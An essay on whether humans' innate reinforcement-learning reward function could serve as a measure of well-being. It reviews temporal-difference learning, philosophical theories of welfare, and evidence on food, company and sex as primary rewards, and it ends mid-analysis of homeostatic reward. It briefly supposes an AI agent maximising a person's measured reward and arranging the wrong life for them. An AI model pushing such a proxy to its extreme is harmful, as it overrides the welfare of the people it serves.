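# Reward functions as models of human welfare: what a life of maximal primary rewards would contain

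## Rewards, reward functions and theories of well-being

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning, with roots in experiments on animal behaviour, that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect more reward. A rule called the reward function assigns a number to each state or event the agent experiences, and the agent gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe learning in animals and people. If people learn in roughly this way, each person has from birth a reward function that gives high numbers to things like food, sex and company and low numbers to injury.

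That possibility bears on the old ethical question of what makes a life good for the person living it. Philosophers call this kind of goodness well-being, or welfare. Perhaps the innate reward function measures well-being, so that the higher a life scores, the better it is for the person living it. To judge this proposal, we need to know fairly exactly what reward is and what a theory of well-being has to explain.

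### Reward, return and prediction error

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. The state covers whatever matters for what happens next, and in an animal that includes the condition of its own body. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with an experiment by Mollenauer (1971), who trained rats to run down an alley for food. Rats that trained hungry ran faster than rats that trained well fed. Another group trained hungry but was tested well fed, and those rats slowed down at once, before they could learn that food was now worth less to them. Barto therefore splits the state into a part inside the animal and a part outside it, so the same piece of food can give a different reward depending on how hungry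 the animal is.

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come. Usually later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds only about 0.39 to the return, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. The closer γ is to 1, the more willing the agent is to accept lower rewards now for higher ones later.

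No agent can see its return in advance, so it has to estimate it. The estimate is the value function, V: for any state s, V(s) is the return the agent expects from there on. Experience corrects the estimate through the reward prediction error, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. It then compares V(s), the value it had expected from s, with r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value it now expects from s′. If the second is larger, things went better than expected and the agent raises V(s); if it is smaller, the agent lowers V(s).

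*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) illustrates the update with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1. The table extends that example. It uses a discount factor of 0.9, starts every value at zero, and adds all of δ to V(s) at each update. Most models add only a fraction of δ, so learning takes many trials in them.

| What happens | r | V(s′) | V(s) beforehand | δ |
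|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, then cheese, for the first time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sound, then cheese, for the second time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A light, then the sound | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sound, then no cheese | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

When the light comes on before the sound, the light acquires a value of 0.9 even though no cheese has arrived yet. The sound and the light have become learned rewards, which psychologists also call secondary rewards. Money is the usual human example. Cheese is a primary reward because it was rewarding without this kind of learning.

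In the second trial, the mouse eats the same cheese and r is still 1, but δ is zero because the mouse now expects the cheese. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued that the activity of dopamine cells in the brain follows δ, and this match is a large part of why neuroscientists took an interest in the framework. The return, however, is a sum of r, not δ. A life of reliable dinners can therefore have a very high return even if the dopamine cells respond little to each dinner.

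### Three things called reward

In ordinary speech, when a mouse finds cheese, the cheese is the reward. Schultz, whom Barto quotes, also uses the word this way, defining rewards as objects or events that bring an animal back for more. A reward signal is an event in the brain, produced by neurons that respond to the cheese. The reward function is the mapping from states to numbers, which assigns, for example, 1 to getting cheese and a large negative number to being bitten by a cat.

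Textbook diagrams make these easy to confuse because they show the environment sending the agent a number at every step. A mouse in a field receives no such numbers from its surroundings. Barto therefore redraws the boundary between agent and environment. The "agent" is only the part of the animal that does reward-based learning, and the "environment" includes the rest of the animal as well as the field. The component that turns states into reward signals, which he calls the critic, is part of the animal's nervous system.

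"A life high in reward" can mean a life with plenty of food and company, or a life in which the brain's reward signals are frequent and strong, whatever causes them. The two normally occur together, but an electrode could produce the signals without the food or company. Anyone who proposes reward as a measure of welfare has to decide whether the signals alone would count.

### What a theory of well-being must do

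Something can be good without being good for anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, but whether it makes the giver better off is a separate question. Well-being concerns only what is ultimately good for a person, which excludes money and other things that people need only as a means to something else.

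A theorist of well-being has to explain which things make a life better for someone and why they do so. Two theorists can agree on the first question and disagree on the second. For example, both may think that pleasure is the only thing that benefits anyone, but one may think it does so because it is pleasant and the other because it fulfils human nature.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. Critics object that an oyster's faint pleasures, if they went on long enough, would add up to more pleasure than eighty years of a rich human life, yet many people would still choose the human life. John Stuart Mill's answer was that pleasures also differ in quality, but it is hard to explain quality as anything other than more pleasantness without giving up hedonism.

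According to desire theorists, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. This view appealed to economists because they could infer preferences from choices without having to measure pleasure. Counting only present desires gives bad results (an angry teenager may briefly want to kill himself to spite his mother), so most versions count desires over a whole life, or those the person would have if fully informed. But even a brilliant, well-informed mathematician might want above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that grass-counting would be best for her, while others think the case shows that the theory is wrong.

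Objective list theorists think that several things, including friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Some also explain why these things are good, for instance by saying that they all develop human nature. The standard objection is that the theory is élitist, because it allows that something could benefit a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. On a compromise view, an item on the list benefits a person only if they also want or enjoy it.

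### The reward account

The proposal that innate reward measures welfare, or the reward account for short, starts from psychology. It rests on three premises:

1. People come to value things by learning from an innate reward function.
2. That function contains their most basic values, because their other values grow out of it.
3. A life that scores highly on it is good for the person.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin examined this line of thought in a conference paper, *AI alignment and human reward* (2021). His poster of the same title defines a person's reward function as their innate disposition to treat stimuli as having values for the purpose of learning what to value. The definition needs the word "innate" because learned values also drive further learning, as in the example of the mouse and the light. Without that restriction, the function would include nearly everything a person cares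 about.

Butlin also notes that reward functions have two roles in the standard theory. They define the best behaviour as whatever maximises reward, and they describe the feedback from which the agent learns. He uses only the feedback role to say what a human reward function is. This is sensible, because an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot may stipulate that the robot does well when it scores well, but nobody has stipulated this for people. We would need an argument to show that what people learn from is also good for them.

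Whether people learn from innate rewards is a question for psychologists. Barto describes reinforcement learning as, with some exceptions, a set of computational tools for artificial systems, which takes the reward signal as given and leaves aside how it is generated. De Font-Reaulx discusses a rival view of reward in people, which he calls the goal-based view. On this view, reward comes from achieving goals that a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. He objects that acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning needs something to guide it. On the goal-based view, that guide would have to be an earlier goal, which would itself have to be acquired, and so on, unless the starting point is innate. This is a fair argument that something must be innate, but it does not show that the innate part is as short and simple as a list headed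 by food and sex.

When Butlin calls innate rewards a person's *most basic* values, he means that the others are learned on the basis of the reward function and depend on circumstances. Had the person grown up elsewhere, they would have learned to love other things. This is a claim about where values come from, and it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose a lonely boy joins a chess club for the company and ends up loving chess. His desire for company explains how he came to love chess, but it would be odd to tell him at fifty that chess matters to his life only to the extent that it still brings him company.

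The remaining premise, that a high-scoring life is good for the person, does not follow from the other two. Evolutionary theory gives some reason for caution about it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treat a primary reward function as good if it leads to evolutionary success across the environments an agent may face. If natural selection shaped human rewards by that standard, they exist because they helped our ancestors to leave descendants. Being healthy and well fed helps people to do that and is also good for them, so what is rewarding and what is good for people should overlap a good deal, though nothing guarantees that they overlap completely.

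### Butlin's question and his test

Butlin came to the subject from AI. One approach to making powerful AI agents beneficial, which he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is to have them learn what people value and then promote it. But people value things in several ways, and the approach doesn't specify which of these an AI should learn. A man who orders dessert every night, for example, makes choices that favour dessert. His considered attitudes oppose it, because he believes he would be better off without it and wishes he could stop. His brain has also stored a high value for ordering it, without his being aware of this, and an innate disposition to treat energy-rich food as rewarding underlies that value. An AI that tried to promote "his values" would do different things depending on which of these it had learned.

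To choose between sets of a person's values, Butlin proposes that a set is a good target only if a life that scored highly on a measure derived from it would be good for that person. Applying this test seems to require a theory of well-being, but Butlin uses rules of thumb instead. He checks a high-scoring life against the sorts of goods that objective list theorists mention, and he distrusts any measure that would give the highest scores to a life of simulated experience or direct brain stimulation. He does not claim that the objective list theory is true. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a more recent work on AI and human flourishing, also sets out the three theories without choosing one.

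*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers having an AI aim directly at well-being, but concedes that science cannot directly observe what is in a person's interest. Researchers can, however, collect data on what people believe makes their lives go well and on what seems in fact to do so. Reward functions are appealing partly because, if people have them, they are facts about brains, and a sufficiently good psychology could find out what they contain.

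A measure passes Butlin's test if high scores go with good lives, even if some good lives score poorly. A contented hermit, for example, might score poorly on a measure that gives weight to company. The test also doesn't require the highest score to belong to the best life.

### A strong claim and a weak one

"The reward account" can therefore refer to two different theses. The strong one is that well-being consists in reward. This is a full theory that competes with the other three, and it answers both of the theorist's questions. The things that benefit a person are those to which their innate reward function assigns positive numbers, and they benefit the person because it does so. Some of the theory's consequences are odd. If someone's innate function assigned zero to company, solitude would not make that person worse off, apart from any effect on their other rewards, even if they had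 learned to want friends or had come to enjoy them.

On the weak claim, reward is only a usable indicator of well-being. Similarly, doctors treat a child's steady growth as good evidence that the child is getting enough to eat, but being tall is not the same as being well nourished, and growth hormone would make the child taller without improving their diet. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists could all accept the weak claim, though each would explain differently why the indicator works. Butlin's test requires only this weak claim.

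One clear case of a high-reward life that is bad for the person living it would refute the strong claim, even if the case were invented, because a theory of what well-being *is* has to hold everywhere. Such cases threaten the weak claim only if people could really end up living those lives. The weak claim is most likely to fail at the top of the scale, since an indicator that is reliable over the ordinary range can stop tracking well-being when somebody tries to push it as high as possible, as an AI agent built to promote people's reward would do.

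De Font-Reaulx defends a view that sounds like the weak claim. He holds that reward signals are evidence of basic value, which a mind tries to estimate and pursue. But he defines basic value as whatever quantity plays a certain part in steering motivation. He imagines a man named Kurt who optimises for holiness. We could explain everything Kurt does in those terms even if holiness did not exist, and we would still have to ask whether his life was good for him.

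## Which things are primary rewards for human beings

Describing a high-scoring life requires knowing which things people find innately rewarding. A primary reward must be something people value without having learned to, and it must be able to teach them to value other things, as cheese can teach a mouse to value a sound paired with it. Similarly, primary punishments, such as pain, are things people dislike without having learned to, and they can teach people to dislike other things.

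Butlin gives examples in two columns. The first lists things that have a positive or negative number in a normal human reward function. Food, sex and "some social interactions" are positive, and injury and illness are negative. The second lists things people have to learn to value, such as ice cream, books, sports and specific friendships. Everyday experience does not settle which column a thing belongs in. Nearly everybody likes company, for example, but perhaps we learned to like it because nearly all of us were held while being given milk in our first months.

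### Food, illness and pain

Newborn babies respond to the taste of sugar with positive facial expressions, and so do newborn rats and other primates, according to *Combined compared to dissociated oral and intestinal sucrose stimuli*. They evidently do not have to learn to like sweetness. Ice cream is therefore an odd example of a learned reward, because a child's first spoonful is presumably rewarding straight away. The child does have to learn that the tub in the freezer contains something sweet. In reinforcement learning terms, the reward r is positive at the first taste, and experience then raises the tub's learned value, V. Reward functions seem to respond to features such as sweetness rather than to categories such as ice cream.

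Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025), in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, argue that the primary reward in food comes from interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. On their view, the signal that keeps food rewarding arises during digestion, as the body registers the energy, nutrients and water the meal has supplied, and the eater is not aware of it. Even taste is only a secondary or proxy reward. Such earlier signals help an animal learn and plan ahead, but they do not sustain the behaviour themselves.

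Experiments on rats give this view some support. When researchers let rats drink an unsweetened, flavoured liquid and infused sugar directly into their stomachs, the rats came to prefer that flavour, although they had not tasted the sugar. *In defense of pleasure* (Sung and Small, 2025) describes how animals generally learn a food's value from its effects on the body, avoiding flavours that preceded sickness and seeking out flavours that preceded a supply of energy. Small is also one of Weber's co-authors. The evidence on people is thinner. The review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* accepts the findings in rodents but warns that they do not establish that the same mechanisms determine children's food choices.

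*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* also raises the serious objection that food put straight into the stomach does not generally reinforce an action unless the volume is large, partly because it takes effect too slowly for the animal to connect it with a particular action. On this view, the flavour rewards the action, and signals from the gut change how rewarding the flavour is. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, add that dopamine cells respond to unexpected food immediately, before it is digested. They treat taste as an estimate of how much good the food will do, and leave open whether animals learn this estimate or inherit it.

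Both signals seem to meet the two conditions for a primary reward. The digestive signal may be too slow to reinforce a lever press, but it teaches rats to value new flavours, and rats do not have to learn to value the signal itself. Sweetness is a stand-in for energy, but its value is still innate if evolution supplied the stand-in. *Palatable Hyper-Caloric Foods Impact on Neuronal Plasticity* notes that mammals prefer sweet solutions whether or not they contain calories, but adds that taste alone does not produce the full reward of a good meal. "Food" in Butlin's first column therefore covers at least two different rewards.

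The implications of the reward account depend a good deal on whether taste or digestion provides more of the reward. Someone fed through a tube gets the digestive reward without the taste, and someone who lives on diet lemonade gets the taste without the digestive reward. If Weber and her co-authors are right, then on this account nourishment would add to welfare, the taste of a delicious dinner would add very little, and people would be unaware of the events that were making their lives go well.

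A few primary rewards can support many learned ones, so evolution does not have to provide a separate reward for every nutrient. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* gives the example of an animal that lacks a particular vitamin. If it eats a food that contains the vitamin, its bodily state improves some time later, and it learns to prefer the food's flavour.

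Learning may even affect when food is rewarding. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes an experiment in which Balleine (1992) trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. He then fed some of them until they were full and tested all of them with a lever that no longer delivered anything. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only after the lever delivered food again and they had eaten it while full. Apparently they had to learn that food is worth less on a full stomach. Mollenauer's rats don't seem to have had to learn this, since they slowed down in the alley as soon as they were well fed, so the two experiments support different conclusions.

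The negative entries are less controversial. Animals that get sick after a meal learn to avoid the food, which is the kind of learning the second condition requires. Rats that receive electric shocks learn to avoid both the shock and a signal that used to come before it. "Pain" would be a more accurate entry than "injury", though, because the learning comes from the pain. A painless tumour is very bad for the person who has it, but it has no effect on what they learn to avoid until it causes symptoms.

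### Company

In the 1950s most psychologists thought that babies came to love their mothers because mothers relieved their hunger, thirst and pain. In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) tested this idea on eight newborn macaque monkeys. Each lived in a cage with access to two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was bare wire mesh. Both gave off heat. For four monkeys only the cloth mother supplied milk, and for the other four only the wire mother did. Harlow recorded how much time the monkeys spent on each mother over 165 days.

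The monkeys that got their milk from the wire mother responded to her less and less as they got older, and more and more to the cloth mother, who had never fed them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if babies love whatever feeds them. Harlow reported in *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959) that when a mechanical teddy bear moved towards infant monkeys beating a drum, they overwhelmingly went to the cloth mother for comfort, whichever mother had fed them. The wire mother fed monkeys just as well, since those that Harlow raised with only a wire mother drank as much milk and gained as much weight as those he raised with only a cloth one.

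Harlow also put four of the monkeys in a strange room for three minutes at a time. When the cloth mother was there, they clung to it at first and later used it as a base from which to explore. Without it, they often froze, crouched or screamed, and they scored about twice as high for signs of distress. He kept testing these monkeys for six months after separating them from their artificial mothers, and they still rushed to the cloth mother whenever it was in the room. Harlow thought this persistence counted against the idea that love is a learned reward, because learned rewards tend to fade fairly quickly once food no longer follows them.

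The experiments involved few animals, but the effect was large and opposite to what the milk theory predicts. They show that infant monkeys do not have to learn to like soft contact. They do not show an innate liking for company, since a block of wood in a towel provides little of it. Harlow also gave the monkeys a box with a door that they could open to look out. Those raised with artificial mothers opened it more often to see the cloth mother than the wire one, while monkeys raised without any mother showed no preference. The attachment to this cloth mother therefore came from experience. This fits Butlin's columns quite well, with some kind of contact in the first and attachment to particular individuals in the second.

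Human children would be a better test than monkeys, but nobody could repeat Harlow's wire-mother experiment on them. Rigoli cites evidence that very young children in every culture studied so far seek closeness, shared attention and collaboration with adults. Adults fed all of these children, so the children could have learned to seek adults out because adults gave them milk, though Harlow's results with monkeys make that explanation less plausible.

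*Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (Tomova et al., 2020) compared loneliness with hunger in adults. The 40 participants were healthy, aged 18 to 40, and had plenty of friends. Each spent one day alone from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., without email, social media or fiction. On another day they went without food for ten hours, and a third, ordinary day was the baseline. The order varied from person to person. At the end of each day, the participants lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and, for comparison, flowers.

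After the day alone, 36 of the 40 participants felt lonelier than they had in the morning. The researchers were most interested in a small part of the midbrain that contains many dopamine cells. They located it in two ways, by using an anatomical atlas and by finding the spots in each person's midbrain that responded most to reward and novelty.

| Measure | Food, after fasting | Company, after isolation |
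|---|---|---|
| Average craving at the end, out of 100 | 80 | 66 |
| Midbrain response to matching pictures, compared with the other deprivation day (region from atlas) | Higher | No clear difference |
| The same comparison (region found by response to reward and novelty) | Higher | Higher |
| Midbrain response to matching pictures, compared with the ordinary day | Not significantly higher | Not significantly higher |

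The last row is surprising because isolation made social pictures stand out by reducing the response to food pictures. It did not clearly increase the response to social pictures themselves. The researchers also trained a computer program to tell food pictures from flowers using brain activity after fasting. When tested on social pictures and flowers, the program was right 54% of the time after isolation, where guessing would give 50%, but it did about equally well on the ordinary day. Another comparison did find that brain patterns for social pictures after isolation were closer to those for food after fasting than to those for food on the ordinary day. Overall, the scans modestly support the comparison with hunger, and people's reports of their own feelings support it somewhat more.

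Even a perfect match with hunger would not show that people value company innately, because all the participants were adults, and adults can also crave things they have learned to want, such as cigarettes. Participants who were lonelier to begin with craved company less after the day alone, so experience may well affect the response. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* later compared the two kinds of deprivation and found that going without food affected hunger and the desire for food almost twice as much as isolation affected loneliness and the desire for contact.

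Harlow's and Tomova's work makes it likely that some form of contact is a primary reward, but it doesn't establish which form. A summary by the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health, *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain's Craving Responses* (2020), reports that the researchers thought it vital to find out next how much contact, and what kind, makes the craving go away. Butlin's phrase "some social interactions" is suitably cautious, but it matters a great deal which interactions it includes, because if ten minutes of pleasant chat with strangers is enough, the highest-scoring life need not contain any friends.

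### Sex

There is less experimental evidence that sex is a primary reward. Rigoli says scholars agree that food, water, painful stimuli and sexual partners are innate incentives for virtually everyone, because they are critical to basic biological needs. He does not describe any test of this for sex, and a good one is hard to think of. Researchers can give sugar to a newborn baby, but sexual interest mostly develops around puberty, after a person has had a decade or more to learn. Innate traits can appear late, as beards do, but learning is harder to rule out when they do.

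Something about sex is very probably rewarding without any learning. All our ancestors reproduced, and it would be very surprising if natural selection had left each generation to discover by chance that sex was worth pursuing. This is a better argument than grouping sex with food as a biological need, which is a little misleading because people can live long and healthy lives without sex.

The argument does not establish what that something is. Perhaps only certain bodily sensations are innately rewarding, and people learn to be attracted to whatever they associate with those sensations. In that case, a partner adds to the score only as a source of sensations, and almost any other source would do as well. Or perhaps attraction to certain kinds of people is itself innate.

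### Why evolution would install these rewards

People find many things rewarding besides having descendants, even though natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Couples who use contraception, for example, still find sex rewarding. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used simulations to show how an agent can end up with more offspring, or more of whatever counts as success, if it finds other things rewarding as well.

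They define an optimal reward function as the one that produces the highest expected fitness across the environments an agent might be born into:

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the life history of an agent with reward function r in one of those environments, F(h) is the agent's fitness over that life, and E is the average over environments and histories. The agent learns only from r and never observes F.

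In the first simulation, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ from one environment to the next. Eating stops the agent being hungry for a single step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink there is a 10% chance at each step that thirst returns. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. These were the numbers in the best one:

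| State | Gain in fitness | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Agents spend nearly all their time hungry, so the first two rows matter most. Thirst doesn't directly affect fitness, yet the best reward function makes being hungry and thirsty slightly worse than being only hungry. This sends the agent towards the water before it has learned that drinking will eventually let it eat. Every reward function that did better than the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because when it was too large, agents kept themselves well watered and did not eat often enough.

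In the second simulation, food came in boxes, and in one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes mildly rewarding in itself. Agents with this function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which an observer would probably have called play or curiosity. As a result, they were ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

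These results suggest that primary rewards are things that were useful in every environment, while rewards that depend on the environment are learned. Water was always useful to the agent, so it was worth building into the reward function, but its location varied, so the agent had to learn it. Of Butlin's examples, food, sex and company would be primary rewards because they have mattered to people everywhere. Ice cream and particular friends would be learned rewards, since ice cream has not mattered everywhere and genes could not specify in advance which friends a person would make.

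But if this principle explains the list, being on it is a poor guide to how much something matters in a person's life. Water was included in the reward function because agents did better with the extra guidance. Something equally important could be missing because people reliably learn to value it without help.

We cannot learn what human beings find rewarding from simulations like these, because the researchers chose the fitness function themselves and searched every option, while natural selection works with whatever variations happen to occur. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) observe in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that theories which derive reward from the body's needs still rely on evolution to explain why the body has those needs. These theories change how we calculate reward, but the list of primary rewards still comes from evolution.

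Addictive drugs are hard to classify. Rigoli counts them as innate rewards because they produce euphoria in virtually all people in all cultures. They also seem to fit Butlin's definition of primary rewards as whatever people value and learn from innately, since people need no training to enjoy the effect and quickly learn to value whatever leads to it. But Rigoli also says that evolution established innate incentives because they improved the species' fitness, and heroin can hardly have become rewarding for that reason. Drugs would therefore not count if primary rewards also had to be things that evolution selected for, as Singh and colleagues assume. The reward account uses Butlin's definition, which implies that heroin can raise a life's score, at least until the other consequences of taking it lower the score.

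### Whether learned rewards join the list

Rigoli's main question is whether learning can add new items to the reward function. When people plan, they imagine where different actions would lead and use this function to assign a number to each outcome. The number is nonzero for things they want for their own sake and zero for things they want only as a means. Money, for example, might get zero because they want it only for what it buys.

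Experimenters can test whether a learned reward is valued only as a means by spoiling the thing it leads to. Parkinson and colleagues (2005) taught rats that a visual cue came before sugar water, then put the rats off the sugar water by giving it to them with lithium chloride, which made them sick. The rats still pressed a lever that turned on the cue but gave no sugar water. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

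Learned rewards may depend less on the original reward the further removed they are from it. In an experiment by Rescorla (1980), animals learned that a visual cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the visual cue. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone. Nobody has tested whether animals in this position would also work to hear the tone. The boy who joined a chess club for the company and ended up loving chess may be a human example.

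Rigoli thinks that people can also acquire new ends just by watching others pursue them. His best evidence is a study by Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008) of children aged three to five. At first, receiving plastic discs for correct answers did not improve the children's performance. After they watched other children receive discs, it did, although the discs had never led to sweets or anything else they wanted. Rigoli infers that the children had come to want the discs for their own sake. They may instead have wanted to share in what the other children were doing, which would make the discs a means to company. The study did not include a test like Parkinson's that could distinguish these explanations. It is also unclear whether people can acquire abstract ends, such as being generous or respecting tradition, in either of these ways.

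If learned rewards count, the list has no fixed end, because almost anything can become one, including a plastic disc. The same reward could also be counted more than once. The mouse from earlier gave the light a value of 0.9, the sound a value of 1 and the cheese a reward of 1. If all of these counted as rewards, one piece of cheese would add 2.9 to its score. The standard theory avoids this by treating the values of the light and the sound as forecasts of the cheese. But that does not work for Parkinson's rats, which still wanted the cue when it no longer forecast anything good, so their cue would need a separate number.

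A reward function that grows through learning would also change over a life. We would have to decide whether to score a woman's twenties by what she valued then or by what she values at fifty. We could also easily raise people's scores by teaching them to love things that are plentiful. The reward account would then look a lot like desire theory and have the same trouble with the mathematician who wants to count blades of grass.

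If learned rewards do not count, the list is short. It would include nourishment, sweet tastes, water, some aspect of sex, soft contact, probably some kinds of company, and freedom from pain and sickness. Curiosity may belong there too, though Rigoli is unsure whether it is innate. Butlin's definition excludes learned rewards by including the word "innate", and the reward account does the same. On this account, a novel adds to a reader's score only through the primary rewards it brings, however much the reader loves it.

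The short list is not yet a reward function, because it does not assign a number to each reward. Studies of hunger and loneliness measure how much people crave food or company after a given number of hours without it, but not how many good meals are worth an evening with friends. Rigoli expects the numbers to differ between people, since some people are more attracted to sweet things than others. The simulated agents' performance changed noticeably when the penalty for thirst changed by a few hundredths, and nobody knows the human numbers nearly that precisely.

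## The highest-scoring life under two models of reward

Without the human numbers, nobody can calculate the score of an actual life. We can still work out what sort of life would score highest, because that depends largely on how the reward for a thing changes as a person gets more of it. The simplest assumption is that it doesn't change, so an hour of company is as rewarding to someone who has just come home from a party as to someone who has been alone all week. A more realistic assumption, which leads to a very different life, is that things are rewarding only to the extent that they relieve a need.

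### Fixed rewards

Suppose that an hour of sex always gives a reward of 8 (including whatever company the partner provides), an hour of eating gives 6, an hour of other company gives 5, and an hour of anything else gives 0. The numbers are invented. The table shows three ways to spend sixteen waking hours.

| Day | Sex | Eating | Company | Anything else | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 hour | 2 hours | 5 hours | 8 hours | 45 |
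| Sex only | 16 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 128 |
| Sex, with enough food to stay alive | 14 hours | 2 hours | 0 | 0 | 124 |

The highest-scoring day is spent entirely on sex, unless the person needs other activities to carry on. Replacing an hour of anything that gives a reward below 8 with an hour of sex raises the total. This holds with discounting too, because the swap raises the reward for that hour however little the hour counts. In the third row, the two hours of eating lower the day's total by 4 points, and the best life includes them only because starvation would end the supply of sex. It would include a job only if the supply of sex also depended on one.

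The highest-scoring life also depends heavily on the reward rates. If company yielded a reward of 8.1 an hour instead of 5, the highest-scoring person would spend every spare hour in company and give up sex altogether. An error in measuring the rates could therefore lead an AI agent trying to maximise somebody's reward to arrange the wrong life for them. Even with the right rates, the result fails Butlin's test, because a life of one repeated activity and just enough food lacks nearly everything that objective list theorists mention.

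Fixed rates are unrealistic even if we ignore how people get used to things. Mollenauer's rats ran more slowly for food once they were well fed. Yet fixed rates can fit laboratory results quite well, and Juechems and Summerfield explain why in *Where does value come from?*. A monkey that works for sips of water starts the day thirsty, and while it stays thirsty, each sip relieves its thirst roughly in proportion to the amount of water. This stops being true as the monkey gets close to having drunk enough, but by then it has stopped working and the researcher has usually ended the session. Using fixed rates to calculate the rewards of a whole life applies them far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them hold.

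Juechems and Summerfield also point out that rewards in standard models disappear as soon as the agent receives them. An agent learning a video game gets points that it cannot save or spend. But animals store energy from a meal, and the amount stored affects how much they want the next one.

### Reward as the relief of need

Keramati and Gutkin put this store into the reward function. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, they describe an animal's bodily state as a point in a space with one dimension for each thing the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature. The ideal state, or setpoint, is another point in the same space. The drive, D, is the distance between the two points, and reward is the fall in drive from one moment to the next:

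r = D(t) − D(t+1)

A meal that reduces the drive from 10 to 7 gives a reward of 3. Getting cold raises the drive, so it gives a negative reward.

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in the 1940s that reward comes from relieving needs. His theory dominated research on motivation for about two decades, but critics objected that it could not explain why money is rewarding, since money doesn't relieve any need by itself. Keramati and Gutkin can answer this objection because their agents also learn by reinforcement. The agents come to value money because it predicts relief, much as the mouse came to value the light that preceded the sound.

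The model allows different ways of measuring distance. The general formula raises each deficit to the power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root. When m and n are both 2, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note, this gives ordinary straight-line distance:

D = √(food deficit² + company deficit²)

Keramati and Gutkin designed the model for bodily needs. They say that it applies only to rewards that the body has a system to regulate, and that extending it to social rewards is a challenge for the future. Yoshida and colleagues are more optimistic, citing Liu and colleagues (2025), who identified a brain circuit that appears to regulate social contact in a similar way. The circuit is in the hypothalamus, a region that monitors bodily needs. Tomova's study of people who spent a day alone also gives the idea modest support. We will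 therefore assume that the need for company is regulated like the need for food.

Suppose a man has a food deficit of 6 and a company deficit of 8, so his drive is √(36 + 64) = 10. He can satisfy the two needs in either order, or satisfy both at once at a dinner party.

| What he does | Drive | Rewards | Total without discounting | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, then food | 10, 6, 0 | 4, then 6 | 10 | 9.4 |
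| Food, then company | 10, 8, 0 | 2, then 8 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Both at once | 10, 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The same meal is worth 2 to him when he is lonely and 6 after he has seen people. On this model, no fixed number of good meals equals an evening with friends, because the number depends on what else the person lacks. This fits some evidence on animals. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

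The model also rewards balance when there isn't enough time to satisfy every need. Suppose the man can remove only 10 of his 14 units of deficit. If he removes 4 units of hunger and 6 of loneliness, he is left with 2 of each and a drive of about 2.8. If he removes all his hunger and only 4 units of loneliness, his drive is 4. With fixed rewards, he would have spent all his time on whichever activity gave more reward. But this result depends on how we measure distance. If the drive were the sum of the deficits, it would be 4 however he divided his efforts.

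### The largest possible total

Without discounting, the total reward over a life of T steps is

[D(0) − D(1)] + [D(1) − D(2)] + … + [D(T−1) − D(T)] = D(0) − D(T)

Every drive between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the drives at the beginning and end of the life affect the total. Keramati and Gutkin compare the drive to height on a hill walk, where going down is rewarding and going up is punishing. However many hills someone crosses, the total descent minus the total climb equals the difference in height between the start and the finish.

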